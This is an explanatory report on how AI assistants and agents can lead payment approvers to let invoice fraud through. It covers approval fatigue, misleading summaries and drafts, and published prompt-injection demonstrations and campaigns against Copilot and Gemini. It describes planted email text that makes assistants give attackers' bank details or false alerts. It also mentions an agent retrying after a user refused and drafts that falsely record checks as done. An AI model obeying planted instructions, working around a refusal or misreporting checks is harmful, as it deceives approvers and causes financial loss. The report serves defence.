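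Of the professional groups researchers have studied, auditors are probably the closest to approvers, and one experiment found that they relied on AI too little. In *Man Versus Machine*, Commerford, Dennis and colleagues (2022) gave auditors evidence that contradicted a client's estimate of a complex value. The auditors proposed smaller corrections when the evidence came from their firm's AI system than when it came from a human specialist. Ibrahim and colleagues call this kind of behaviour algorithm aversion, in which people ignore a machine's accurate recommendations, sometimes because they have seen it make mistakes.

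An approver could easily show both this tendency and automation bias, though the two may look like opposites. The auditors discounted a warning, and acting on it would have meant a difficult conversation with the client. The simulator students failed to look for problems that the aid hadn't reported. An approver who distrusts the assistant's flags but doesn't examine unflagged requests will miss frauds whether or not the assistant flags them. In both cases the approver lets the payment through because that takes less effort and causes less friction.

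Professional scepticism about AI therefore doesn't necessarily make an approver safer. It protects against a false assurance that a request is genuine, but it can also lead the approver to dismiss a correct warning. It doesn't help when the assistant displays nothing, because the approver has no statement to doubt.

### Approving an agent's requests without reading them

AI agents often ask a person for permission before a risky step, which is meant to keep the approver in charge. But approvers who answer many of these prompts may stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue.

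The best figures come from programming. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most of those prompts are probably for safe, routine commands and deserve approval, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness. A finance team might also approve 97% of its invoices without making a mistake.

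Hyrax reports a more revealing test, in which human testers caught only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while an automated classifier blocked 937 (89%). People blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic had an interest in the outcome because it used its comparison of people and software to justify letting the software decide by default, but the gap between them is very large.

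Fatigue explains only part of this, because the testers let through more than 80% of the dangerous commands even early in a session, when they were presumably fresh. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) suggests another cause. It analysed 290 reports of problems with agents that work on users' files, and found that human review played a part in 105. In 80 of the 105, users had allowed the agent to act without asking, often because the alternative was hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt lacked information that users needed. For example, a short command to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the script run.

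People also click approval buttons just to make prompts go away. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) surveyed 16 users of AI agents. Only 3 said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 said they chose "Always Allow" simply to dismiss them. The sample is tiny, but people tend to underreport bad habits, so the true share may be higher. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview study of software practitioners, warns against taking repeated approval as a sign of growing trust, since it may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to get on with the work. One interviewee refused several requests, but the agent then tried another approach.

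An agent may therefore keep trying after an approver refuses a prompt. If the approver rejects a payment because the bank account looks unfamiliar, an agent told to clear overdue invoices might look for another way to pay the same supplier.

There seem to be no comparable figures for payments. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) comes closest, with a simulated agent that tries to spend money, send messages or delete things beyond what the user requested. The study's prompts describe each action without recommending approval. An assistant in a finance department might well present a payment as "ready to approve", so that the approver sees a recommendation along with the request.

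Payment prompts should be easier to understand than programming commands, because everyone knows what it means to send $48,000 to a packaging supplier. Staff may also read them more carefully, since a payment is hard to reverse and carries the approver's name. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans and about 3% of its individual prompts. Some of the rejected plans are surely matters of taste, but the higher rate suggests that people engage when a request looks like a real decision.

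Even an approver who read the prompt carefully would not detect the packaging fraud once the fraudster's account was in the supplier record, because the prompt would repeat that account number.

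## Do summaries and drafts make a fraudulent request look more legitimate?

A summary can make a fraudulent request look more legitimate because it tends to keep the request and leave out the clues to fraud. This can happen even when the assistant works as intended and no attacker has altered what it writes. Experiments on shopping show that AI summaries influence people's judgment, but nobody seems to have tested the effect on payment requests. A summary can also help an approver if the company sets up the assistant to point out a changed bank account.

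### What a summary leaves out

Suppose the email from the packaging supplier's stolen mailbox reads like this:

> Hi Dana, attached is invoice for the September boxes, $48,000. Kindly note our bank is under audit and can not receive funds, so use only the new account on the invoice. This must be done by Friday or we can't release your next order. I am travelling so phone will not work, just confirm by reply. Thanks, Tom

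An assistant that condenses each request into a sentence or two might produce this:

> Tom has sent the September invoice for $48,000, to be paid by Friday, with new bank details. Action needed: update the account and confirm by reply.

The summary is accurate, but Dana no longer sees the clumsy English, which may not sound like Tom, or the strange excuse about an audit. The summary also turns the threat to hold back the next order into an ordinary due date. The line about the phone matters most, because it discourages the one check that would expose the fraud. A summary could easily leave it out, since it isn't something Dana has to do.

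The sender's address is genuine here, but in the fake ServiceNow emails it was a clue. A summary that gave only the chief executive's name would leave that clue out. A summary that mentions "a link to the invoice" also doesn't show where the link leads.

People seem to judge an email partly by how credible its sender appears. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants rated 35 AI-written phishing emails and found them less suspicious when the sender seemed more credible, a moderate correlation (−0.44). A summary that shows only a familiar name may make the sender seem more credible than the full address would.

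If a summary leaves out clues to fraud, staff can find them only by reading the original messages. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) makes this point about AI-drafted legal documents, where a lawyer can't tell from the text that a fact is missing and can find it only by redoing the work. Checking a short email is quick, but reading a thread of 30 messages takes up most of the time the summary saved.

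Summaries can also change the tone of the original. Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, found that summaries by four older models differed in sentiment from the original in about 22% of cases. Many of these changes were towards neutral. For example, 9% to 13% of the summaries of news interviews turned a negative text neutral, although 7% to 9% turned a neutral text negative. Current models may do better, but a company that asks for brief, professional summaries is in effect requesting a somewhat more neutral tone.

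Unlike the email, the summary also presents the request in clean prose, inside the employer's own software and in the same layout as every genuine request. If the software sorts messages by urgency, it might also label the request a priority because of the Friday deadline.

However, a summary also removes some of what makes a fraudulent email persuasive, such as the logo and the invented conversation in the fake ServiceNow emails. A line such as "invoice for nearly $50,000, no purchase order number" would probably convince fewer people than the original email. Summaries probably help a fraudster most when the email is clumsy but the request sounds routine.

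### The Apple Intelligence case

The best-documented case of an assistant making scams look more legitimate comes from phones. In August 2024, Apple was testing Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features for its phones and computers. Android Authority's *Apple Intelligence is falling for phishing emails* (2024) reported that users of the test version had found phishing emails marked as priority in the Mail app. The feature seemed to judge importance from the text alone, ignoring the sender's address. Phishing emails often claim to be urgent, so a feature that works this way would tend to rate them as important.

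The problem continued after Apple released the features to the public. Crikey's *Apple’s new AI feature rewords scam messages* (2025) describes an Australian whose phone summarized and prioritized a scam email about a tax statement. Another user posted a scam email that the phone had marked as priority and summarized as being for security purposes. A third posted a summary of a fake US postal service text message.

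Daswin De Silva, a professor of AI at La Trobe University, told Crikey that summaries could make people more likely to fall for scams because they make all messages look the same. That is plausible, but the evidence is a handful of users' examples, which show that the feature could promote a scam but not how often it did. The tax notification also described the payment as "pending preparation for Lodgement", which is odd enough to make some readers suspicious. No study seems to have measured whether the feature led more people to lose money.

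Apple's changes mostly addressed a different complaint, from the BBC and others, that summaries turned news headlines into false ones. Android Authority reported that in a test version of iOS 18.3, Apple switched off summaries for news and entertainment apps, labelled the feature as a beta and put the remaining summaries in italics. heise online's *iOS 18.3* noted that summaries for communication apps stayed on, and that italics alone don't tell users a summary may contain errors. News summaries later returned in test versions of iOS 26, with what the technology site Gotechtor described as a warning that summarizing may change a headline's meaning.

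These labels help when a summary misrepresents the original, but they do little when it accurately summarizes a lie, as in the packaging email. Apple (2025) also described protections against scams, such as disabling links in messages its filter classifies as spam. Those should stop some fraud, but a scam that gets past the filter can still end up in a tidy summary.

### Do people trust a summary more than its source?

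People don't seem to trust summaries more than the original text, but summaries can still change their decisions. Researchers at the University of California San Diego had 70 people read either product reviews or AI summaries of them. According to ScienceBlog's *Chatbots Are Rewriting What You Think About the Products You Buy*, people said they would buy the product 84% of the time after reading a summary and 52% after reading the original. The university's account, *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, attributes this to summaries that were more positive about the products than the reviews were. The study was small, and participants weren't spending their own money.

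In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) asked 278 people to consider buying four Amazon products, including a camera and a dog leash, for a friend. Participants read the product description, then an AI summary and four customer reviews in either order, and rated the product on a five-point scale after each step. The researchers had edited the summaries to be clearly positive or negative, so a summary often contradicted the reviews.

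When a summary and the reviews conflicted, participants sided more with the reviews, which they also ranked as more helpful. The published model implies that a summary moved ratings about 0.9 points in its own direction when people read it before the reviews, but only about 0.4 points when they read it afterwards. The reviews had about the same influence in either order.

Negative summaries accounted for most of this. When people read the summary first, a negative one lowered ratings by about 1.5 points, while a positive one raised them by only about 0.3. The product descriptions may already have made a good impression, leaving ratings little room to rise. An approver who expects to pay the packaging supplier is in a similar position, so a reassuring summary may not change their mind much. The greater danger is that they never open the email that might have changed it.

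Participants also underestimated the summaries' influence, much like the people in Pearson's face experiment who said they had ignored the guidance. The summary changed ratings more than the reviews did in about 28% of cases, but participants ranked it as more helpful in only about 16%.

This experiment probably makes summaries look safer than they would be at work, because everyone had to read the reviews. Wang, Goyal and colleagues cite research showing that people click on fewer links when a search engine gives them an AI summary. The reviews also contained contrary evidence that could correct a misleading summary. In the packaging case, the fraudster wrote the email, and the summary agrees with it.

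Even an ordinary summary can give deceptive text more weight than it deserves. Zhai and Ching (2026), in *AI Summary Overrepresents Fake Reviews*, studied Amazon's review summaries, which are based on themes that many reviews mention. Fake reviews tend to praise the same general merits, so they influence the summary more than the average star rating. After Amazon introduced the summaries, the sales ranks of products likely to have fake reviews improved by around 20%, while those of products sold by Amazon itself worsened by around 10%. Other changes in the market could explain part of that gap.

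If an assistant that summarizes a whole email thread favours repeated points, as Amazon's system does, a fraudster could benefit from repeating a false story. In the fake ServiceNow emails, for example, the attackers wrote every part and described the same purchase in each.

### When AI fills in the invoice fields

Many accounts payable tools read an invoice and copy the supplier's name, the amount and the account number into a form for someone to check. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment on a similar task at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. They showed 162 members of the public answers that an AI model had extracted from articles about endangered animals, such as the location of a study or its main finding. The researchers had planted errors in about 30% of the answers.

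One group checked the answers against the full article, a second against three passages retrieved by a search tool, and a third against an AI-written explanation. The times below are for correct judgments only. The other two columns are calculated from the published accuracy and acceptance rates.

| Help with checking | Time per answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|
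| Full article | 46 seconds | 91% | 74% |
| Retrieved passages | 33 seconds | 84% | 81% |
| AI explanation | 25 seconds | 98% | 40% |

Explanations nearly halved the checking time, but people who relied on them missed more than half of the errors. Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups, because the explanations also led people to accept more of the right answers. This could easily mislead a finance manager, because when nearly all the fields are right, a tool with explanations will look fast and accurate, and its weakness will show only on the few that are wrong.

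The study's design put explanations at a disadvantage. Irons and colleagues told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, but they prompted the model to justify the answer. An assistant that actually checked the answers might do better. A vendor could still make the same mistake by asking a model to explain why a field is correct instead of asking whether it is.

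Most invoice fields are also simpler than a study's main finding. The kind of help made no significant difference to accuracy on short facts such as a location, and accuracy differed mainly on lists and summaries. Staff may therefore notice a miscopied account number about as well with or without an explanation.

But the software copies the fraudster's account number correctly from the packaging invoice, so an explanation that the number matches the invoice is true. Even an approver who checks every digit against the invoice will find that everything agrees. The useful comparison is with the account that the company paid last time, which isn't on the invoice.

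### Does the employer's endorsement lower people's guard?

Staff may assume that someone has tested the software their employer gives them. An approver might therefore check less after reading a summary in the company's payment system than after pasting the same email into a public chatbot. This seems likely, but there is no evidence for it yet.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research on AI tools that organisations offer through their own channels, including tools for employees. It distinguishes between suspecting that an answer may be wrong, checking it, and acting on it, which studies often combine. All 18 studies it lists measured or inferred whether people acted on the answer, but only six examined checking and two examined suspicion. The review calls the effect of a branded interface "understudied" and concludes that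 nobody has shown whether an organisation's backing makes people check less.

*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) provides some indirect evidence. In the study, 199 people were given six factual questions and a chatbot that got half of them wrong. Participants could look up anything, and a browser extension recorded which pages they visited. Some checked every answer and others never checked. This depended mostly on what they already thought of chatbots, including how much they trusted them, and less on the answers themselves.

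If an employer's endorsement raises that trust, it could lead some people to stop checking. That is only an inference, since no employer had endorsed the chatbot in this experiment. An endorsement could also have little effect on the many staff who distrust their company's software.

Employers often add a notice that AI can make mistakes. Blanchard and colleagues found that such general warnings had weak and mixed effects, while descriptions of where a system tends to fail looked more promising. For an approver, "this summary was written without checking who owns the bank account" would be more useful than a general warning.

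### Drafted replies and approval notes

No experiment seems to have tested whether a ready-made reply or approval note makes an approver less likely to check a payment request. The argument that it does is an inference from how people treat drafts in other settings.

Suppose the assistant offers Dana a reply: "Thanks, Tom. We've updated your account and will pay on Friday." Dana can send it with one click. Dana would then seem to have made the supplier a promise, and calling to verify the account would mean reopening a matter already settled in writing.

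A drafted approval note could do more damage, because colleagues rely on it. If the assistant copies the pattern of earlier notes, it may write "bank details confirmed with supplier" before anyone has called. If Dana approves the note without noticing, the record will show a check that never happened, and the person who releases the money will have a good reason not to call either.

The closest experiment comes from medicine. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes a simulation in which 20 primary care physicians reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained serious errors. At least 65% of the physicians missed each error, between 35% and 45% sent the faulty drafts unedited, and only one corrected all four. One draft treated a child's dangerous complication of diabetes as a stomach bug, and only five physicians noticed.

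The physicians were working in their own field, which makes the result more relevant to approvers than most experiments with the public. But the study had no group that wrote replies without drafts, so it can't show how many of the errors the drafts caused. A tired physician might have missed the child's symptoms even without a draft.

People often don't edit drafted text once they accept it. In *Content-Driven Local Response* (2025), a study of AI help with email replies on phones, participants didn't edit 92% of the suggestions they accepted. Many of those suggestions may not have needed editing.

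Staff don't accept everything, though. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), 75 healthcare workers in New York used only 19.4% of the drafts available to them. The drafts people use may also be better than the ones they discard. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) reports 0.27 errors per used draft and 0.69 per discarded draft. Failures to refer a patient for more urgent care were slightly more common in the used drafts, but there were only 132 used drafts, so the difference amounts to one or two messages.

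If finance staff behave similarly, they will reject drafts with the wrong name or amount and keep those that read well. The reply to Tom reads well, but it agrees to something nobody has verified, which is hard to notice by reading it.

### When a summary exposes the fraud

An approver with 40 requests to clear may skim Tom's email and miss the new bank account, especially if the fraudster mentions it in passing near the end. A summary that puts the change in its first line would help. Summaries are most likely to help when the assistant is looking for something specific.

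*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of assistant on court files averaging about 55 pages. When someone is sued over a debt and doesn't respond, a court can rule for the company that claims the money, but it should first check that the paperwork meets certain requirements. For each requirement, the assistant recommended whether to find it satisfied and quoted the relevant lines from the file.

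The researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and had each review 12 cases, with or without the assistant. Students who had it were about 26% faster per requirement and 5.3 percentage points more accurate. The gains were largest where they had to search many pages for a particular fact. For example, errors about the balance of the debt fell by 62%.

Much of this improvement came from rejecting fewer valid cases. The assistant's effect on catching invalid ones varied by type of problem. Students with the assistant caught 17 of 18 cases where the company's final request didn't match its original claim, and students without it caught 11. For problems with the debtor's address, the assisted students caught 12 of 19 and the others 13. These numbers are small, but the first comparison is encouraging because checking a request against an earlier document is close to what an approver needs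 to do.

A general summary may not bring the same benefit. Worledge and colleagues cite an experiment by Nielsen et al. with 206 law students, in which AI summaries of legal complaints did not make their work faster or better. Highlighting passages in the complaints cut the time by 30% with no measured loss of quality. Highlights and quotations show the reader the original wording, where Tom's remark about the phone would still be visible.

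For the packaging request, a company could instruct its assistant to report any change of bank details first, compare the account with past payments and quote anything that discourages a call. The summary might then look like this:

> This is a new bank account. The last 31 payments to this supplier went to a different one. The only evidence for the change is this email, which includes the line "phone will not work, just confirm by reply".

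Software that only compares account numbers would miss the remark about the phone. A more careful fraudster would leave that remark out, but the summary would still give Dana a reason to call, whereas the first one gave only an account to update.

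## Can an attacker control what the assistant tells the approver?

An attacker can sometimes control what the assistant tells the approver. Security researchers have made Microsoft's and Google's assistants answer an ordinary question with an attacker's bank details and show false security warnings in email summaries. In most of these demonstrations, the attacker only had to send the victim a message. Many such attempts fail, and the companies have fixed several of the flaws. Criminals now include instructions for AI assistants in real invoice scams, but none of the cases described here shows a company losing money because an approver believed a manipulated assistant.

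### How planted text becomes an answer

Suppose Dana clicks "summarize" on the email from the packaging supplier's stolen mailbox. The assistant's software combines its vendor's standing instructions, Dana's request and the text of the email, perhaps with the attached invoice, into one stream of text and passes it to the language model. The software then shows Dana the model's response.

The model should obey the instructions from the vendor and Dana, and treat the email only as material to summarize. Developers label each part of the input and train models to respect the labels. But a model learns this distinction from examples, and the software does not enforce it. An ordinary invoice form is safer in this respect, because the software treats whatever a supplier types into the amount box as an amount.

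Prompt injection exploits the lack of such a barrier. If the model follows instructions the fraudster planted in the email, Dana sees the fraudster's words in the employer's own software. *Phishing emails are baiting your AI assistant* (Arntz, 2026) points out that this can make the assistant seem to recommend a fraudulent request.

Reading the email carefully may not help Dana, because attackers can make the planted text invisible on screen. Arntz notes that whether the hidden text reaches the model depends on how the tool extracts and prepares the email. Removing hidden text would stop some attacks but not all. *Fake Email Thread Tricks AI Summarizer Without Hidden Text* (Ahmed, 2026) reports a case in which a made-up conversation was enough. The fake ServiceNow emails also contained a made-up conversation, although Microsoft did not suggest that it was aimed at assistants.

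An assistant that can search the company's mail gives the fraudster more time. The planted email can sit unopened in Dana's inbox until Dana asks the assistant about the supplier. The assistant's search then finds the email and passes it to the model.

### Getting the fraudster's answer twice

The demonstration closest to payment fraud came in August 2024 from Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents. Its co-founder Michael Bargury showed that an attacker could send an email that made Microsoft Copilot give the attacker's account when asked for a supplier's bank details. The attacker needed neither a password nor access to the victim's mailbox. Microsoft said at the time that it was working with Bargury to assess the findings.

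This attack targets an approver who is trying to be careful. Suppose Dana reads the packaging email, feels uneasy about the new account and asks the assistant, "Which bank account do we have for this supplier?" The assistant searches the company's mail, finds a message the fraudster planted there, and replies with the new account number. Dana now seems to have two sources that agree, the email and the assistant, but the fraudster supplied the account number in both.

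The assistant's answer looks like a completed check, and Dana may even record it as one, whereas without the assistant Dana would have had only one doubtful email and an unanswered question. If a second approver asks the assistant the same question, the planted message may produce the same answer.

The assistant's confirmation should worry Dana. Even if the change of account is genuine, older records will show the old number, so an assistant that "confirms" the new one must have found it in the request or another recent message. Dana could discover this by asking where the number came from and opening that document, but Dana asked the assistant in order to avoid searching the records.

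An assistant that prefers the most recent email would report the false account even without a hidden instruction. An attacker can make this more likely by adding a hidden instruction to ignore the older invoices that would expose the conflict.

Zenity demonstrated the same attack on Google's Gemini in August 2025. Again, the attacker only had to put a message where the assistant would read it. Google said it had recently added further layers of defence. The two demonstrations, a year apart, suggest that the weakness was not limited to Microsoft's product, though they don't show how often either assistant would have given a real user the wrong account.

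### False warnings inside summaries

In July 2025, 0DIN, a Mozilla programme that pays researchers for finding flaws in AI systems, published an attack on Gemini's email summaries. Hidden text in an email made Gemini add a false warning to its summary that the user's password had been compromised, with a phone number to call. As before, the attacker only had to send an email and wait for the user to ask for a summary. Google said it had seen no evidence of anyone using the method against real users and was strengthening its defences.

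Approvers are often told to confirm requests by phone. A manipulated summary of the packaging email could list the fraudster's number as the supplier's, and Dana might feel that calling it counted as a check. The call would not independently verify the request, because the number came from the requester.

*CO-PILOT, DISENGAGE AUTOPHISH*, by the security company Permiso, describes a similar attack on Microsoft Copilot. Permiso tested three places where staff can ask Copilot about an email: the "Summarize" button in Outlook, a chat panel beside the Outlook inbox, and Copilot in Teams, Microsoft's workplace chat program.

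When the planted instruction was obvious, Copilot refused to summarize the email. Longer and more natural emails produced less consistent results. Outlook's button sometimes gave a normal summary and sometimes showed traces of the planted text. The chat panel was usually more cautious but followed hidden instructions in some email programs. Teams was the easiest to manipulate and tended to add the attacker's text to the end of a normal summary. In one version, that text was a false security alert with a link.

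An approver has no reason to expect this difference, because all three tools have the same name. Someone who gets a refusal in Outlook might take it for a glitch and try again in Teams, where the protection didn't work. Testing the assistant in one program therefore doesn't show that it is safe in another.

Permiso got Copilot to give the user a false message. It also got Copilot to look up recent Teams messages and put their contents into the attacker's link, so that clicking the link would send the information outside the company.

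Permiso reported the flaw on 23 January 2026, and Microsoft reproduced it five days later. Microsoft finished rolling out the fix on 11 March and published the flaw the next day as CVE-2026-26133. For the roughly seven weeks between report and fix, an approver would have had no way of knowing about the flaw.

Permiso argues that the attack is dangerous mainly because people trust the assistant's summary panel more than emails, which they have learned to doubt. This is plausible, but Permiso tested only the software, not what users believed. In the shopping experiment described earlier, people sided more with the original reviews than with an AI summary when the two conflicted. Permiso also gives no success rates, so its results show that the attack was possible in each program but not how reliably it worked.

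Fixing one flaw has not ended this kind of attack. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) describes three more ways an email could make Copilot leak data. The attacks worked even if the victim never opened the email, as long as an ordinary request led Copilot to retrieve it. Microsoft fixed the three flaws between 17 September and 15 November 2026, and the researchers knew of no real attacks. The flaws did not give anyone false answers, but a fraudster could use leaked data about which invoices were due and who usually approved them to write a much better version of the packaging email.

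### Planted instructions in real invoice fraud

Criminals have been trying to influence AI tools for more than a year. SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* describes a September 2025 email posing as a Booking.com invoice. It contained hidden instructions for any language model reading it to classify the message as benign. The instructions were meant to influence the security software that decides whether an email reaches the inbox, not a summary for staff.

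In mid-2026, prompt injection in email was still usually aimed at AI security tools. Scholten and Filar (2026), in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection*, wrote that almost all the prompt injection their company, Sublime Security, saw in real email tried to get these tools to judge the email harmless. When such an attack succeeds, the approver sees no flag on the email.

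Attacks on the assistants that staff use have since appeared. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the email security company Barracuda described several real examples in October 2026. In one, an invoice email contained hidden text instructing an AI summarizer to add a false priority task to its summary: change the supplier's payment details.

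This fits an approval workflow closely. An approver who opens the task list in the morning would find the change of bank details already there, perhaps between a missing purchase order and a late delivery. The list would not show that a stranger had written that task. Mascellino notes that Barracuda, which analysed the campaign, did not say how widespread it was.

Sublime Security found a larger set of clues in a campaign on 22 October 2026, which *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes in detail. The emails carried invoices for about $88,000 from a company posing as a North American cybersecurity firm. The senders pretended to be co-founders or chief executives of the target organisations and typically wrote to financial controllers. The emails also included a 10% discount that would soon expire and an invented chain of earlier replies. For a human reader, this was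 much the same fraud as the fake ServiceNow invoices.

The emails also contained invisible instructions for AI tools that summarize mail or act on it. The attackers seem to have expected at least some financial controllers to use such tools. It is unclear whether any assistant followed the instructions or any company paid. Adding such instructions to a fraud that already works on people takes almost no effort, so their presence is only weak evidence that they work.

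### Many attempts fail, but tailored ones do better

The best figures on attack success come from *Your Mailbox Is Mine* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2025), which tested email agents, meaning assistants that can search, draft, send or delete messages as well as summarize them. The attacker knew only the victim's email address and could only send mail to it. The attacks aimed to steal information, send phishing emails to the victim's contacts, fill or empty the mailbox, or give the user a false answer.

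Standard prompt injections succeeded only 4.58% to 8.13% of the time. Wu and colleagues explain that a planted order conflicts with the agent's standing instructions and with the user's request. If Dana asks for a summary and the email contains an order to forward private messages, the order looks out of place, and the model's safety training also makes it likely to refuse. These results suggest that models can usually tell instructions from ordinary text when the instruction is crude, although software developers sometimes describe them as unable to do so.

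Low failure rates offer less protection when an attacker can send thousands of emails. If 1,000 companies used assistants that failed at these rates, one standard attack on each would succeed against roughly 46 to 81 of the assistants. Fewer of the attacks would lead to a payment, because the fraudster would still have to persuade the approver.

Wu and colleagues then wrote attacks specifically for email agents. These presented the harmful step as a necessary part of the user's request rather than openly competing with it. They succeeded in 353 of 480 controlled trials (73.54%). In a separate test, the researchers hijacked all 63 real email applications they tried, needing fewer than two attempts on average for the first success.

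The 73.54% figure combines all four goals, so it isn't the chance that an assistant would give a false bank account. The agent's response counted as a false answer only if it exactly matched a set text, such as a message to pay a bill through the attacker's website. A false bank account might be easier to produce, because it requires only a small change to an otherwise normal answer, or harder, because a company's genuine records might help the model resist. The study did not test either possibility.

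Asking the user to confirm each sensitive action would limit several of these attacks. About 90% of the applications acted without asking, and the other six required confirmation. But confirmation doesn't stop a false answer, because the assistant only displays text and takes no action for the user to confirm. The problem is worse in an approval workflow, where the false answer misleads the same person who gives the confirmation.

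Most of the general-purpose defences that Wu and colleagues tried were ineffective against the tailored attacks. A prototype that checked the email's claims against the mail system before the agent acted on them was effective. The same idea should apply to payments, but the check would need a source outside the mailbox, because the mail system can't be used to confirm who owns a bank account.

The researchers reported their findings to 67 vendors. Twenty-two formally acknowledged the risk, and the findings led to 16 entries in the public register of software flaws. Some of the other vendors may have made changes without announcing them.

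Some evidence from real email is also reassuring. In a single week, a researcher named Wescott saw a few dozen unique cases of phishing emails padded with hidden, harmless text to fool AI-based spam filters, but told IT Brew, "We did not see it work". These emails targeted filters and used irrelevant text instead of direct instructions, so the finding doesn't fully apply to an assistant that answers an approver's questions.

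### What Microsoft's filter catches

Microsoft began filtering email for prompt injection in July 2026. According to its customer notice *MC1422060* (2026), the filter looks for content that tries to manipulate AI assistants and quarantines the messages it flags with the highest confidence. A quarantined email never reaches the assistant, which is safer than relying on the model to ignore the planted text.

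The filter started as a preview and became generally available in September. It is on by default, but only for organisations with Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Plan 2 or Microsoft 365 E5. A small company on a cheaper plan could have Copilot in its inbox without this protection. The notice gives no hit rate or false-alarm rate. It also describes the threat mainly as stealing information or exposing how an assistant works, so it is hard to judge how well the filter would catch an instruction to report a different bank account.

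An email filter also covers only email. If the fraudster uploads the $48,000 packaging invoice through a supplier portal, the planted text reaches the assistant without passing through the filter. The same is true of planted text in a document that a colleague downloads from a website and saves in a shared folder.

*ASCII smuggling crosses over from AI prompt injection to phishing evasion* (Kochavi and Wolstencroft, 2026) describes an unexpected result of Microsoft's work on this filter. Researchers had built a search for invisible characters that attackers can use to hide instructions from people while keeping them readable to AI models. On 8 February 2026, the search matched about 21,000 messages. The next day it matched more than 1.3 million, and later that month the daily count reached 2.37 million.

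The emails that the researchers sampled offered business loans and contained no instructions for an AI assistant, although the activity had looked like a huge attack on AI assistants. The senders had put invisible characters inside words such as "funding" so that spam filters would not recognise the words. The heavy use of these characters lasted about three months. Microsoft reported that over 99% of the messages triggered other protections that did not depend on detecting the invisible characters.

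Before the surge, most of the matches were harmless, such as tests by security researchers. This suggests that few criminals were hiding instructions in this particular way at the start of 2026, though they could have been hiding them by other methods or writing them in plain sight. The October invoice campaign shows that the situation had changed by the autumn. Counting suspicious characters is also a poor way to measure the threat to approvers, because one well-aimed invoice matters more to them than a million loan offers.

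### When the criminal already has the mailbox

A criminal who has broken into someone's email account can use that person's assistant directly. The criminal doesn't need to trick it with planted text, because the assistant treats the intruder as its user.

Hardy (2026), in *Your attacker has an AI assistant too*, a column in the Jamaica Observer, opens with a company that pays a genuine invoice from a real supplier into the wrong account. The request to change the account came from the managing director's own address, matched the director's style, and mentioned a conversation that had really taken place. Hardy's headline refers to a security demonstration that month, probably one by Barracuda, since the date and main details match. Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, links the Barracuda demonstration to Barracuda's research for that year's Black Hat security conference.

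Barracuda's *AI-enabled email accounts could become the ultimate insider threat* (2026) describes a demonstration in which attackers started with a stolen employee account. They used Copilot to identify the executives and draft an email to the chief executive in the employee's style. A link in the email let them take over the chief executive's account.

The attackers then asked Copilot for recent financial emails, including invoices and upcoming transfers. Within seconds it listed a payment of $247,500 that was awaiting final approval. They had Copilot write to the finance team in the chief executive's usual tone, mention the payment and ask for an urgent change to the recipient's bank details. They also diverted the finance team's replies away from the chief executive so they could answer any questions themselves. In the simulation, the finance team changed the details and paid.

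This is much like the packaging fraud, except that an assistant does the reading and imitating in moments. If the finance team's own assistant compared the message with earlier ones, it would probably find the style consistent.

Copilot found emails that the chief executive was entitled to see and wrote a message that the chief executive could have asked for, so the attack doesn't depend on a flaw that Microsoft could patch. A company can restrict what an assistant does with payment information or watch for unusual account activity, but it can't easily stop the assistant from helping whoever has logged in.

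Barracuda, which sells products meant to stop this kind of attack, calls the attack "not fundamentally new" and argues that the assistant mainly makes it faster. That seems right, but the demonstration did not measure how much faster, because nobody carried out the same attack without Copilot. It also can't show how often real finance staff would have paid, because its result came from a controlled simulation.

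Stolen accounts are common enough for the method to matter. Capstone Technologies Group's *Microsoft Disrupts EvilTokens Operation Behind AI-Powered Cybercrime* reports that Microsoft seized 50 websites connected to a criminal service that had hit 12,000 Microsoft 365 inboxes. The service also abused AI, but its customers did not necessarily use the victims' own assistants. The intercepted emails in AFP's survey also suggest that many criminals already have the access this attack requires.

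### Has anyone lost money this way?

None of these cases documents a company that paid a fraudster because planted text changed what an assistant told an approver. Zenity, 0DIN and Permiso demonstrated attacks on products, Barracuda simulated the $247,500 theft, and the reports of real invoice campaigns do not show that anyone paid.

The closest claim of real losses concerns AI agents that browse the web. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, describes two campaigns found by the security company Zscaler. In these campaigns, hidden instructions on websites led agents to make unauthorized payments, "resulting in financial losses". An AI model wrote the summary, which gives no amounts and identifies no victims. The agents made the payments by themselves, so the case would be weak evidence about an approver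 who reads an assistant's answer and then decides.

Losses of this kind would be hard to find even if they had happened. After a fraudulent payment, investigators would see a false email, a changed bank account and a staff member's approval, and would probably record it as ordinary business email compromise. To discover the assistant's part, they would need a record of what it displayed that day, which the company may not have kept. The approver might not remember whether the account number came from the email or from the assistant.

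Criminals also have little need for prompt injection so far, since ordinary business email compromise already works well. Prompt injection would be most useful against companies whose staff have learned to doubt emails but still check them by asking the assistant.

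## When is an approver with an assistant better than either alone?

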